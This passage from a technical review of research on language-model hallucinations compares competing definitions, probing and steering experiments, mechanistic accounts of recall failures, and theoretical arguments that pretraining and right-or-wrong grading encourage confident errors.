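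A common way to reduce hallucinations is to have a model decline to answer when its certainty is low. Such methods did well on errors in general but much worse on errors made with high certainty, and methods based on prompts did worst. Classifiers that read the model's internal state did better on these errors. In the Ebola example, a model could know the correct year, 2019, but answer "2018" with high certainty after a particular prompt and still pass a check based on resampling.

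Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that they provoked the errors to study them, and that errors in ordinary use may have other triggers. They also required an exact match with the reference answer, so a correct answer could be counted as wrong because of its wording. In a manual check of 40 supposed errors, they found one such case.

### The test by rephrasing

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) rephrase the question and consider knowledge accessible if at least one version elicits the right answer without a hint or a change to the model's weights. They also want to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors. They count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, whatever the model's probabilities were.

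Their labels apply to a question and a particular model. Let *c*<sub>0</sub> be the original prompt and *V*(*Q*) a set of other conditions for asking the question *Q*. The conditions combine paraphrases, instructions such as "Return a concise answer only", and settings that control the randomness of the output. Each response is correct, expresses uncertainty, or commits to a wrong answer. If the response to *c*<sub>0</sub> is correct, there is no hallucination. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels:

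- **Semantic illusion:** the response is correct under at least one condition in *V*(*Q*).
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no response is correct, but at least one expresses uncertainty.
- **Confabulation:** every response, including the one to *c*<sub>0</sub>, commits to a wrong answer.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah's ark.

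The following table applies the labels to four possible sets of responses about the Ebola vaccine, with only two extra conditions.

| Original question | Paraphrase | Instruction that allows "I don't know" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2019 | 2018 | Semantic illusion |
| 2018 | I don't know | 2019 | Semantic illusion |
| 2018 | 2018 | I don't know | Expressed uncertainty |
| 2018 | 2015 | 2018 | Confabulation |

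In the third row, the user who asked the original question got a confident wrong answer, which is what Kim and colleagues want "hallucination" to mean. But under the formal rule, the question counts as expressed uncertainty, not hallucination, because the model's reply to another prompt contained an admission of ignorance.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They used 30 paraphrases of each question, three instructions and five randomness settings. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked that they kept the meaning and gave no hints. They also compared the probability of the right answer under the paraphrase and under the original question. The difference was centred near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so the paraphrases do not seem to give the answer away.

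Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30, with a kappa of about 0.8. Changing the randomness settings also had a limited effect. Llama repeated its exact wording only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use about ten paraphrases with little or no randomness, and check on their own data that the labels have stabilized.

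With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added a fourth instruction, to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of confabulations fell to 4%, expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, and semantic illusions barely changed, at 64%.

The fall from 36% to 4% shows that for most of the questions these models could not answer, their responses would include at least one admission of this if the prompt allowed it. That suggests an easy remedy for confabulations, though it would replace a wrong answer with no answer. The fall does not mean that the models gave users fewer wrong answers, because the new instruction was an extra test condition and the responses to the original questions did not change.

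### What the existing methods corrected

If the labels identify different problems, they should predict which remedies work. Kim and colleagues tested this with 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They gave the methods only the original questions, not the paraphrases or labels.

Seven of the methods rely on an estimate of the model's uncertainty. The table shows their average results, in percent, using the labels from before and after the researchers added the fourth instruction.

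| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, before | 34.2 | 35.6 | 22.9 |
| Errors missed, after | 50.4 | 35.9 | 30.8 |
| Detected errors corrected, before | 3.9 | 29.5 | 0.0 |
| Detected errors corrected, after | 2.2 | 30.4 | 0.4 |

Of the errors they detected, the methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Before the relabelling, they detected both types about equally well, so the difference was in correction. After the relabelling, they missed half of the confabulations, but these confabulations were the 4% of errors for which the models never admitted ignorance, even when invited to.

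Methods that supply outside knowledge did better, correcting about 20% of confabulations, but that is still low for methods designed to provide missing facts. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material may often not contain the fact the model lacks. These methods corrected semantic illusions more often than confabulations.

One objection is that confabulations resist correction by definition, since the label applies only to questions the model gets wrong however they are worded. The researchers reply that the methods were not given the other prompts, and that the gap also appears with methods that do not use paraphrases. This answers only part of the objection. If a model fails on dozens of attempts, a method that draws another answer from the same model will probably fail too, whether or not it uses a paraphrase. The result is still useful to a developer, because ten paraphrases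 can show in advance that a simple remedy is unlikely to work. But it adds little to the test itself as evidence that the knowledge is missing from the weights.

Another of their conclusions is weaker. The detectors gave higher hallucination scores to expressed uncertainty than to either type of hallucination. Kim and colleagues treat this as a failure because they don't consider an admission of ignorance a hallucination. But nearly all the questions in that category had been classed as confabulations before the relabelling. The models had therefore answered the original questions confidently and wrongly, and a user would want a detector to flag those answers.

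### An audit of 91 papers

Kim and colleagues also examined how other researchers deal with these distinctions. They collected 91 papers about text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and sorted them by definition:

| What counts as a hallucination | Papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error | 36 |
| A confident or plausible error | 32 |
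| Output unfaithful to a source | 19 |
| Output that is logically inconsistent with itself | 4 |

Only 19 papers still used something like the original comparison with a source. The audit also recorded whether each paper had checked if the errors persist when the prompt changes. It lists 48 papers as cases where removing at least some errors requires outside knowledge or retraining. In 41 of these, the check was not done or did not apply. Not all 41 are oversights, because the list includes test collections such as RAGTruth, which did not propose a remedy. The audit's summary covers only the 31 papers that passed earlier filters for their definition and treatment of uncertainty. It reports that most of those calling for new knowledge had not tried other prompts first.

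Some of the audit's classifications are debatable. It places *HalluLens* among the papers that count any factual error as a hallucination, although that paper explicitly rejects this definition and proposes separate tests for hallucination and factual error. The counts are a reasonable guide to how varied the definitions are, but individual entries need checking.

The researchers also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before revealing their own scheme. Nineteen chose the availability of knowledge, meaning whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has, as an important basis for classification. The cause of the error came second, with 18. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish uncertainty from hallucination, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

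### One word, conflicting labels

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" differently from Kim and colleagues, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. Farquhar and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that varies between identical attempts, while Kim and colleagues use it for an error that no change of prompt corrects. The next table compares the labels for five patterns of answers about the Ebola vaccine. In all five, the model never expresses uncertainty and its answer to the original question is wrong.

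| Pattern of answers | Farquhar and colleagues | Simhi and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2018, however anyone asks | Not a confabulation | Ignorance | Confabulation |
| A different wrong year each time, on every prompt | Confabulation | Ignorance | Confabulation |
| Sometimes 2018 and sometimes 2019, on the same prompt | Confabulation | No label | Semantic illusion |
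| Always 2018 on the original prompt, but 2019 on some paraphrases | Not a confabulation | Ignorance | Semantic illusion |
| Always 2019 on a neutral prompt, but always 2018 after added text | Not a confabulation | Error despite knowledge | Semantic illusion |

Only the pattern in the second row is a confabulation in both senses. The pattern in the fourth row counts as ignorance under the strict test by Simhi and colleagues but as accessible knowledge under the test by Kim and colleagues, because only the latter rephrase the question. Anyone who claims that a method "detects confabulations" therefore needs to specify which definition they are using.

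### One old label, several remedies

None of these experiments gave the model a document, so the errors are extrinsic under the 2022 rule. That label covers at least three situations that call for different responses. If the model has the fact but fails to use it, changing the prompt or steering the model may be enough. If it lacks the fact, it needs a document or further training, or it should decline to answer. If it learned a falsehood, it may repeat the mistake consistently, and a method that detects errors by checking whether answers vary will then miss it.

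The remedies for the two types of error overlap. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, outside knowledge helped with both types, and helped more with semantic illusions. A developer who always provides a relevant document may not need to find out whether the model already had the fact. Finding out matters mainly when documents are expensive or unavailable, or when the developer must choose between rewording a prompt and retraining a model.

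The results are also evidence against inferring an error's cause from the kind of question, as *HalluLens* does when it treats errors on questions from Wikipedia as failures to use knowledge. *HACK* compared which questions pairs of models could answer and found an overlap of about 0.64 on Natural Questions, where 1 would mean that both models knew the same answers. Among the questions that both models could answer, they mostly got different ones wrong. The same wrong answer to a question can therefore come from missing knowledge in one model and a failure to recall it in another.

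None of the experiments gave a model an article to contradict, so they provide no comparable evidence about intrinsic errors. Simhi and colleagues leave questions accompanied by documents to future work.

### Prompts, luck and model size

A label obtained by asking again depends on how the researchers ask, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Adding prompts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because in a semantic illusion the model has already given the right answer once. Their confabulation rate is therefore an upper limit on how often prompts cannot bring out the model's knowledge. Even a perfect set of prompts could not show that a fact is absent from the weights, since a model may store a fact that no prompt brings out.

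The opposite mistake is also possible, because a right answer among many attempts may be luck. Suppose a model has learned only that the FDA approved the Ebola vaccine at some time from 2015 to 2020, and picks one of the six years at random on each attempt. Its chance of saying "2019" at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − (5/6)<sup>10</sup>, or about 84%. The rule would then usually label the error a semantic illusion, although the model never knew the year. Real attempts are not independent, particularly when the sampling has little randomness, so the risk may be smaller. It should also be much lower for questions with thousands of plausible answers, such as those that ask for a person's name.

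Correct answers were often rare in Kim and colleagues' experiments. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma was right on about five of the 30 paraphrases (17%) and Llama on about four (13%). Some of these correct answers may be guesses. Even when the model has the knowledge, a user who rephrases a question once or twice would often not get a correct answer, and could not tell which answer to believe. Some of the 29.5% of semantic illusions that the methods corrected may also have been corrected only because the model had a second try.

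Simhi and colleagues' rule of six right answers out of six almost rules out luck. A model guessing at random among six years would pass about once in 47,000 tries. Their rule for ignorance is less reliable, because a model with a 17% chance of being right on each independent attempt would get all six wrong about a third of the time and be labelled ignorant.

These choices help explain why the studies disagree widely about how common each type is. Errors despite knowledge were at most about 10% of the labelled errors in *HACK*, while semantic illusions were 62% of the errors in the later study. The models and questions also differ, and Kim and colleagues filtered their questions to build a controlled dataset, so neither figure estimates how often models in general fail to use what they know. The finding that the two types respond to different remedies is more robust, since it appeared in both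 groups' experiments and with several kinds of remedy.

The models are also small. Simhi and colleagues worked mainly with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, although they also found that a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma made errors with high certainty despite having the knowledge. The two models in the 2026 study have 8 and 12 billion parameters. Larger models learn more facts, so the proportions of their errors that come from ignorance and from failed recall could be very different.

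*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) collected 4 million responses from 13 models and sorted facts by whether a model had encoded them and how easily it could recall them. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts on the test but often failed to recall them. Failures were most common for obscure facts and for questions that reverse the usual direction, such as asking for a person's child instead of the child's parent. The models recalled some of the facts they had missed when they were allowed to reason before answering.

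Based on those results, most errors by the largest models would be failures of recall, and the distinction would matter more for them than for small models. But the percentages apply to one set of facts, and this study also infers knowledge from models' answers. GPT-5 answered only about half of the *SimpleQA Verified* questions correctly, and that score alone cannot show how many of the remaining answers the model had stored.

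## Evidence from inside the model, 2023 to 2026

Repeating or rewording a question shows only what a model writes. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record the numbers it computes as it produces each word. If contradictions and unsupported additions came from two different processes, those numbers should differ consistently between the two types of error across tasks. Some groups have looked for such differences, and others have changed the numbers to see whether this causes or prevents errors.

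### Hidden states, attention and probes

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token it reads or writes. The hidden state passes through dozens of layers, each of which adds to it in two steps.

The first step is attention, in which several units called attention heads work in parallel to copy information from earlier tokens into the current one. Each head gives the tokens so far weights that add up to 1, so a head that gives "2019" a weight of 0.8 takes most of its information from that token. In the second step, a feed-forward network changes each token's state separately. Earlier research suggests that these networks store much of the model's parametric knowledge. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's state into a probability for every possible next token.

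A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from hidden states. To build one for hallucinations, researchers have people mark the errors in a model's outputs, record the hidden state *h* at each token, and fit a set of weights *w* and a constant *b*:

probability of an error = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results, and the function σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe predicts errors well, the hidden states contain information correlated with errors. This does not show that the model uses the information, or that the information is related to the cause of the errors.

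### Probes on labelled errors

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes on errors in three tasks, using the 2022 definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. Llama 2 13B summarised news articles, continued conversations using a supplied sentence of background knowledge, and described restaurants from lists of attributes. Three annotators marked the smallest spans that would have to change to make each response faithful. A token counted as hallucinated if at least two of them had marked it. By this measure, 28% of the news summaries, 70% of the dialogue replies and 54% of the restaurant descriptions contained an error.

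The researchers also used artificial errors. For the news task, they took summaries that people had deliberately edited to be wrong. For the other two tasks, they mostly kept a correct response and changed its source. For example, one description correctly called a restaurant a pub, and they created an extrinsic error by deleting "pub" from the list of attributes. One reply called Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century, and they created an intrinsic error by changing the background sentence to call him one of the least known.

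The table gives F1 scores for deciding whether a response with natural errors contains any hallucination. The probes in the third and fourth rows were all trained on the same, smaller amount of data.

| What the probe learned from | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors, same task | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Artificial errors, same task | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Natural errors, same task, less data | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
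| Natural errors, the other two tasks | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| No probe: random guesses at the best rate | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| No probe: a professional annotator | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Probes trained on natural errors from the same task did better than the professional annotator on all three tasks. The dialogue scores are inflated because 70% of the replies contain an error and even random guessing reaches 0.79.

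The probes carried over poorly to other kinds of data. On restaurant descriptions, probes trained on artificial errors or on errors from the other tasks did no better than guessing. A probe trained only on news summaries had an F1 score of 0.06 on them, presumably because it flagged almost nothing. F1 depends on the cut-off as well as the signal, so this probe might still have ranked the descriptions usefully.

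CH-Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes do not generalise between tasks, but the news summaries are an exception. A probe trained without news summaries scored 0.68 on them, nearly as high as one trained on the same amount of news data, so the tasks may share some signal. The researchers leave open whether the probes learned peculiarities of each dataset or whether no consistent signal exists.

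### Accuracy by type

CH-Wang and colleagues also found that extrinsic errors were easier to detect than intrinsic ones at every layer, and that both were generally easiest to detect in the middle layers. They suggest that intrinsic errors may come from misunderstanding the source, and extrinsic errors from failing to find the desired information in it.

The experiment cannot test that explanation, because the published curves for the two types come from the edited news summaries, in which people wrote the errors. The researchers ran these texts through the model and recorded its hidden states, which can show how the model processes an error it reads but not how it makes one.

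The difference in accuracy also has a simpler explanation. Extrinsic errors were 1.8 times as common as intrinsic ones, so a probe trained on both had more extrinsic examples to learn from. F1 also tends to be higher for the more common type, because the same number of false alarms lowers precision less when there are more real errors to find. These probes were trained only to separate hallucinated text from faithful text. Training a probe to tell intrinsic errors from extrinsic ones would be a more direct way to look for two processes.

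Another result suggests that the probes detect a mismatch between a response and its source, much as an outside detector would, rather than the origin of an error. The researchers gave responses written by Llama 2 13B to the 7B and 70B versions of the model and trained probes on those models' hidden states. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy across the models, even though the 7B and 70B versions had not written the errors.

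### Attention and the two types

*The Map of Misbelief* makes a stronger claim for the distinction, that the two types call for different detectors. It tested six open models, using the short Wikipedia questions and invented names from *HalluLens* to elicit extrinsic errors. For intrinsic errors, it used passages that lack the answer to a question, and the parts of FaithEval with false or self-contradictory passages.

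They compared two main approaches. One draws ten answers and calculates their semantic entropy, which is high when the answers differ in meaning. The other, called RAUQ, needs only one answer. Its developers had noticed that some attention heads pay less attention to the preceding token when a model is about to make a mistake. RAUQ therefore computes a confidence *c*<sub>*t*</sub> for each token from the token's probability *p*<sub>*t*</sub>, the attention *a*<sub>*t*</sub> to the token before it, and that earlier token's confidence:

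*c*<sub>*t*</sub> = *α* *p*<sub>*t*</sub> + (1 − *α*) *a*<sub>*t*</sub> *c*<sub>*t*−1</sub>

Suppose *α* is 0.5, the token has a probability of 0.9 and the previous token had a confidence of 0.8. The new confidence is 0.69 if the attention is 0.6, but only 0.49 if the attention is 0.1. RAUQ averages the negative logarithms of these confidence values in each layer and takes the highest average as the answer's uncertainty.

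In one new version of RAUQ, *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is instead the average attention to all the tokens of the prompt, which should be low when a model ignores the passage. Semantic entropy was the best detector of extrinsic errors but did poorly on intrinsic ones, which versions of RAUQ like this one detected best. On FaithEval's self-contradictory passages, for example, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.47 for Qwen 2.5 7B, slightly worse than guessing. The original RAUQ reached 0.71 and the new version 0.72.

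The paper attributes the good results to how much a model attends to the passage it is given, but the score depends almost entirely on the token probabilities. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so its average attention over a prompt of 500 tokens cannot exceed 0.002. In the example above, the attention term would then contribute at most 0.0008 to a confidence of about 0.45. The paper reports that attention to the prompt alone and attention to all earlier tokens give nearly identical results because the values are so low.

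Perplexity, a simpler measure that also uses the token probabilities, reached 0.50 on the same passages. Answer length may explain some of the difference. The factor *α* lowers the confidence of every token except, presumably, the first, which has no predecessor, so RAUQ tends to rate long answers as less certain. The researchers also chose *α* to maximise AUROC on the same tests used to compare the methods, which favours all versions of RAUQ.

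A more basic problem is that the intrinsic tests include a passage with each question, while the extrinsic tests include only the question. A detector that works on one group and fails on the other may be responding to the presence of a passage. The paper's results for Mistral 7B suggest this. Uncertainty scores were low for questions that the passage answers, higher for questions it does not answer, and highest for invented names, which come without a passage. But the signal for unanswerable questions was less distinct within the dataset those questions came from.

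The intrinsic tests also mix errors with different origins:

- If a passage contradicts itself, the model may copy one of the two statements. It may copy the same one every time, so its ten answers agree and semantic entropy stays low.
- If a passage is false, a model that gives the true answer has probably recalled it from training.
- If a passage lacks the answer, the model has to recall one or guess.

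Several processes may be behind "intrinsic hallucination", so a detector's average score over these three groups is weak evidence about any one of them. This study, like the study of probes, measured only correlations. Neither study changed anything inside a model to see whether an error would appear or disappear.

### Whether a name seems familiar

Experiments that do make such changes have found one plausible cause of invented answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about named basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as a player's place of birth. They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two facts correctly and as unknown if it got everything wrong, and left out the cases in between.

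They then analysed the hidden state at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Each direction is a fixed list of numbers that can be present in a state to varying degrees. Many directions correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic.

Of the two directions that stood out, one was active almost only for known names, including LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". The other was active for unknown names, including the invented player Wilson Brown and the nonexistent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Both responded this way for all four kinds of names. The directions that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

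To test whether the directions affect behaviour, the researchers used steering, as in *HACK*. They added a multiple of one direction to the hidden state while chat versions of the models answered 100 questions about unknown names, and they used random directions as a comparison. Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly every question, and it could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model went from declining a question about Wilson Brown to inventing an answer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

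These additions were roughly twice the size of the hidden state, so they could push a model into states that it would never reach in ordinary use. A further experiment avoided this problem by altering the model's weights so that no part of it could write the "unknown" direction into the hidden state. Refusals fell sharply, which is good evidence that the small model normally relies on that direction when it declines to answer.

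Ferrando and colleagues also found that certain attention heads in later layers carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the model uses them to answer. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction to a known name reduced that attention, which suggests that the same signal both makes refusal more likely and interferes with recall.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model from Anthropic, appears to have a similar mechanism. When a user asks a question, signals that lead to a refusal are active by default, and signals for a familiar name suppress them. The model declined to say which sport the unknown "Michael Batkin" plays. When researchers strengthened the signals for a familiar name, it named a sport, apparently at random.

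This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. The signals for a familiar name were weakly active, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. The explanation is incomplete because the changes had to be large, and strengthening the signal for an unknown name alone did not make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan.

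The Karpathy answer and a wrong answer from a model that had learned a false fact would both be extrinsic under the 2022 rule, but only the Karpathy answer involves a mistaken signal of familiarity. The experiments identify one process that can produce extrinsic errors, but they do not show that extrinsic errors all come from the same process. They also used questions without documents, so they do not show whether the same signal contributes when a model contradicts a source.

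### How a remembered fact can override a document

An error that contradicts a document looks like a failure to read it, but the model may have read the document correctly and still written something it remembered. Suppose the prompt contains the sentence "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019", and the model learned the wrong year, 2018, from its training text. It has just written "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in" and must choose the next token. In simplified form, the following happens:

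1. Attention heads find the year in the document and copy it into the current hidden state. This adds 3 points to the score for "2019".
2. Feed-forward networks in later layers respond to the words "first Ebola vaccine" with what the model learned in training. They add 4 points to "2018" and 0.5 points to "2019".
3. The model adds up the contributions, which gives 3.5 points for "2019" and 4 for "2018".
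4. It converts the scores into probabilities. If these are the only two candidates, "2018" gets 62% and "2019" gets 38%.

The points are invented, but the model does add results together in this way. Each layer adds its result to the same running total, so information from the document and from training can compete there. If the model writes "2018", the error is intrinsic, even though it comes from a false memory.

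If an attention head in another model copied the wrong date from a longer document, that error would also be intrinsic, but the cause would be misreading. A clearer document could help that model, while the first model would need to rely less on its memory.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked for this kind of competition in Llama 2 7B. They calculated two scores for each annotated answer in RAGTruth. The first measures how similar the generated text is to the parts of the document that each attention head attends to. The second measures how much each feed-forward network changes the model's prediction of the next word, which the researchers treat as a sign of how much parametric knowledge the network adds.

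Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average document score for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones. The feed-forward networks in the later layers changed predictions more in hallucinated answers. Both patterns fit the account in the list above. But a feed-forward network can change a prediction without adding a fact, for instance by correcting grammar. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores are approximate.

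They also examined whether the model had focused on the wrong part of the document when it hallucinated. GPT-4o judged the passage with the most attention to be relevant to the error in 77.5% of cases, so the model usually seems to have found the right passage and lost the information later. This weakens the guess from 2020 that intrinsic errors arise because a system represents the article poorly, although an attention head can focus on the right sentence while the model still misinterprets it. The measure also makes more sense for contradictions than for additions, because there is no right passage to find when a model invents something the document never discusses, such as a three-dose schedule.

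### What the changes to Llama showed

Sun and colleagues then put random values in place of the attention scores of 32 heads that tend to copy text, and separately multiplied the contributions of five late feed-forward networks by ten. Both changes affected the probability of truthful answers more than the same changes to neighbouring parts of the model did. These parts therefore matter when the model writes a faithful answer, but disturbing them in truthful answers does not show that they caused the errors in hallucinated ones.

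A second experiment comes closer to that. While the model was writing, a program used the two scores to estimate each token's risk of hallucination. When the risk was high, the program strengthened the copying heads and weakened the late feed-forward networks. In the Ebola example, halving the contribution of the feed-forward networks would leave 3.25 points for "2019" and 2 for "2018", raising the probability of the correct year from 38% to 78%. GPT-4o compared answers written with and without this adjustment and judged that it reduced hallucinations to some extent. Because the program changed both parts at once, the result does not show whether stronger copying or weaker memory caused the reduction.

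The two scores are also somewhat useful for detecting hallucinations. On RAGTruth, the better of two versions of the detector reached an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama 2 7B, only slightly above the best alternative's 0.73. On a second dataset the lead was larger, 0.79 to 0.71. If too much memory and too little copying explained nearly all the errors, and the scores measured both well, we would expect the detector to be much more accurate.

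Sun and colleagues also selected questions that Llama could answer correctly without the document. When Llama answered these truthfully with the document, it used the document more and its parametric knowledge less than it did in hallucinated answers. This comparison cannot show whether knowing a fact makes a model more faithful, because the two groups also differed in whether the answers were truthful, and the researchers had already found that truthful and hallucinated answers differ in this way.

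Sun and colleagues combined contradictions and unsupported additions in a single category, which is the main limitation of their study for deciding whether the two types come from different processes. RAGTruth labels them separately, so researchers could repeat the adjustment and count each type. If weakening the late feed-forward networks reduced both by a similar amount, that would suggest a common origin in memory. If it reduced only one, that would strengthen the case that the labels mark different processes. The test would need the same prompts for both types, which *The Map of Misbelief* did not ensure. The models would also have to make the errors themselves, which they did not do in the probe study's comparison by type.

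## Training, grading and deliberate falsehood as causes, 2021 to 2026

A model's internal processes result from its training, so researchers have also looked for causes of errors in what training rewards. Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large collection of text. During post-training, developers make it more useful, for example by having it imitate good answers or by rewarding responses that score well. Both stages can lead to false statements, and some of those that arise in post-training may be deliberate.

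### Why predicting text produces errors

Adam Tauman Kalai and his colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that pretraining would cause such errors even if the training text contained no mistakes.

The argument compares writing statements with the easier task of recognising valid ones. Suppose half the statements in a test are valid, drawn from the same kind of text as the training data, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Let |*V*| be the number of possible valid statements and |*E*| the number of possible false ones. A language model can take the test by calling a statement valid whenever it gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. If *m* is the share of the test it gets wrong, the probability *err* that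 it writes a false statement satisfies:

*err* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and the actual frequency of those statements.

The result follows from the two ways a model can misclassify statements. If it classifies a false statement as valid, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it produces the statement more often than picking falsehoods uniformly at random would. If it classifies many valid statements as invalid, a well-calibrated model must give everything it classifies as invalid about as much total probability as those valid statements have in the training data. When false statements greatly outnumber valid ones, almost all of that probability goes to false statements.

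For example, suppose the training data omit someone's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Of these, 364 are false, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date gets 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the model rejects them all, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

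Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small, because a model that gave these statements too much or too little total probability could predict text better by correcting it. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else could avoid every error, but it would predict ordinary text badly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore calls hallucinations inevitable only for models without post-training. OpenAI's web summary of the paper also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

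### Facts that appear only once

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. For these, the paper derives a more specific limit from the singleton rate *sr*, the share of the *N* training examples that state a fact found in no other example. If each question has at least |*E*| wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%:

*err* ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

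If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a pretrained model should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong. The corrections to this estimate matter for smaller datasets, and with perfect calibration they lower the minimum error rate to about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) presented an earlier version of the result that did not include prompts or the option of declining to answer.

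In the mathematical setting of this result, a model can memorise every fact in its training data, including those that appear only once. The unavoidable errors concern facts missing from the data, and the singletons give an estimate of how common those are. Similarly, if 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Real models also fail to learn some of the facts in their training data, so their error rates can be higher.

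### Whether one account covers both types

The paper's example of an intrinsic hallucination is a wrong answer to the question "How many Ds are in DEEPSEEK?". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. Missing information cannot explain this error, because the word is in the prompt. The paper attributes it to a model poorly suited to the task, because language models read tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spells the word out and counts correctly.

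The general inequality covers this error as well as the birthdays, because *E* can be any set of errors. It shows that a model that cannot recognise invalid statements will write them, but not why it fails to recognise them. The paper lists several possible reasons: facts without a pattern, an unsuitable model, problems too hard to compute, prompts unlike the training text, and mistakes in that text. The limit based on singletons applies only to facts without a pattern, so it would not explain why a model misreports a date in an article it has just received.

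True additions fit the theory less easily. The vaccine's brand name, Ervebo, is a valid statement unless a researcher counts everything missing from the article as an error. Under that rule, many of XSum's summaries would also contain errors, but the proof assumes that training examples contain none. According to the paper, error rates should be even higher when the training data contain errors, which is consistent with the effect of XSum's mismatched summaries.

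### How grading can reward guesses

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer when it does not know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under these rules, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining.

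The researchers examined ten popular tests and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking scheme may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four older tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, also give no credit for abstaining.

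*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so models trained on their ratings can learn to sound confident whether or not they are accurate.

The paper's remedy uses the same kind of penalty as the alternative SimpleQA score described earlier, but derives it from *t*, the confidence a model should have before it answers. A wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so a model with a probability *p* of being right can expect to score:

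*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive, and therefore better than declining, only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. The 2025 paper prints two, but its formula gives three. The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | 1 point (*t* = 0.5) | 3 points (*t* = 0.75) | 9 points (*t* = 0.9) |
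|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A model that is 60% sure the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 should answer if the penalty for a mistake is one point, but decline if it is three.

Penalties of this kind are old. The paper newly proposes stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust to the threshold, and using such questions in mainstream tests as well as specialised hallucination tests.

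### A trial of stated penalties

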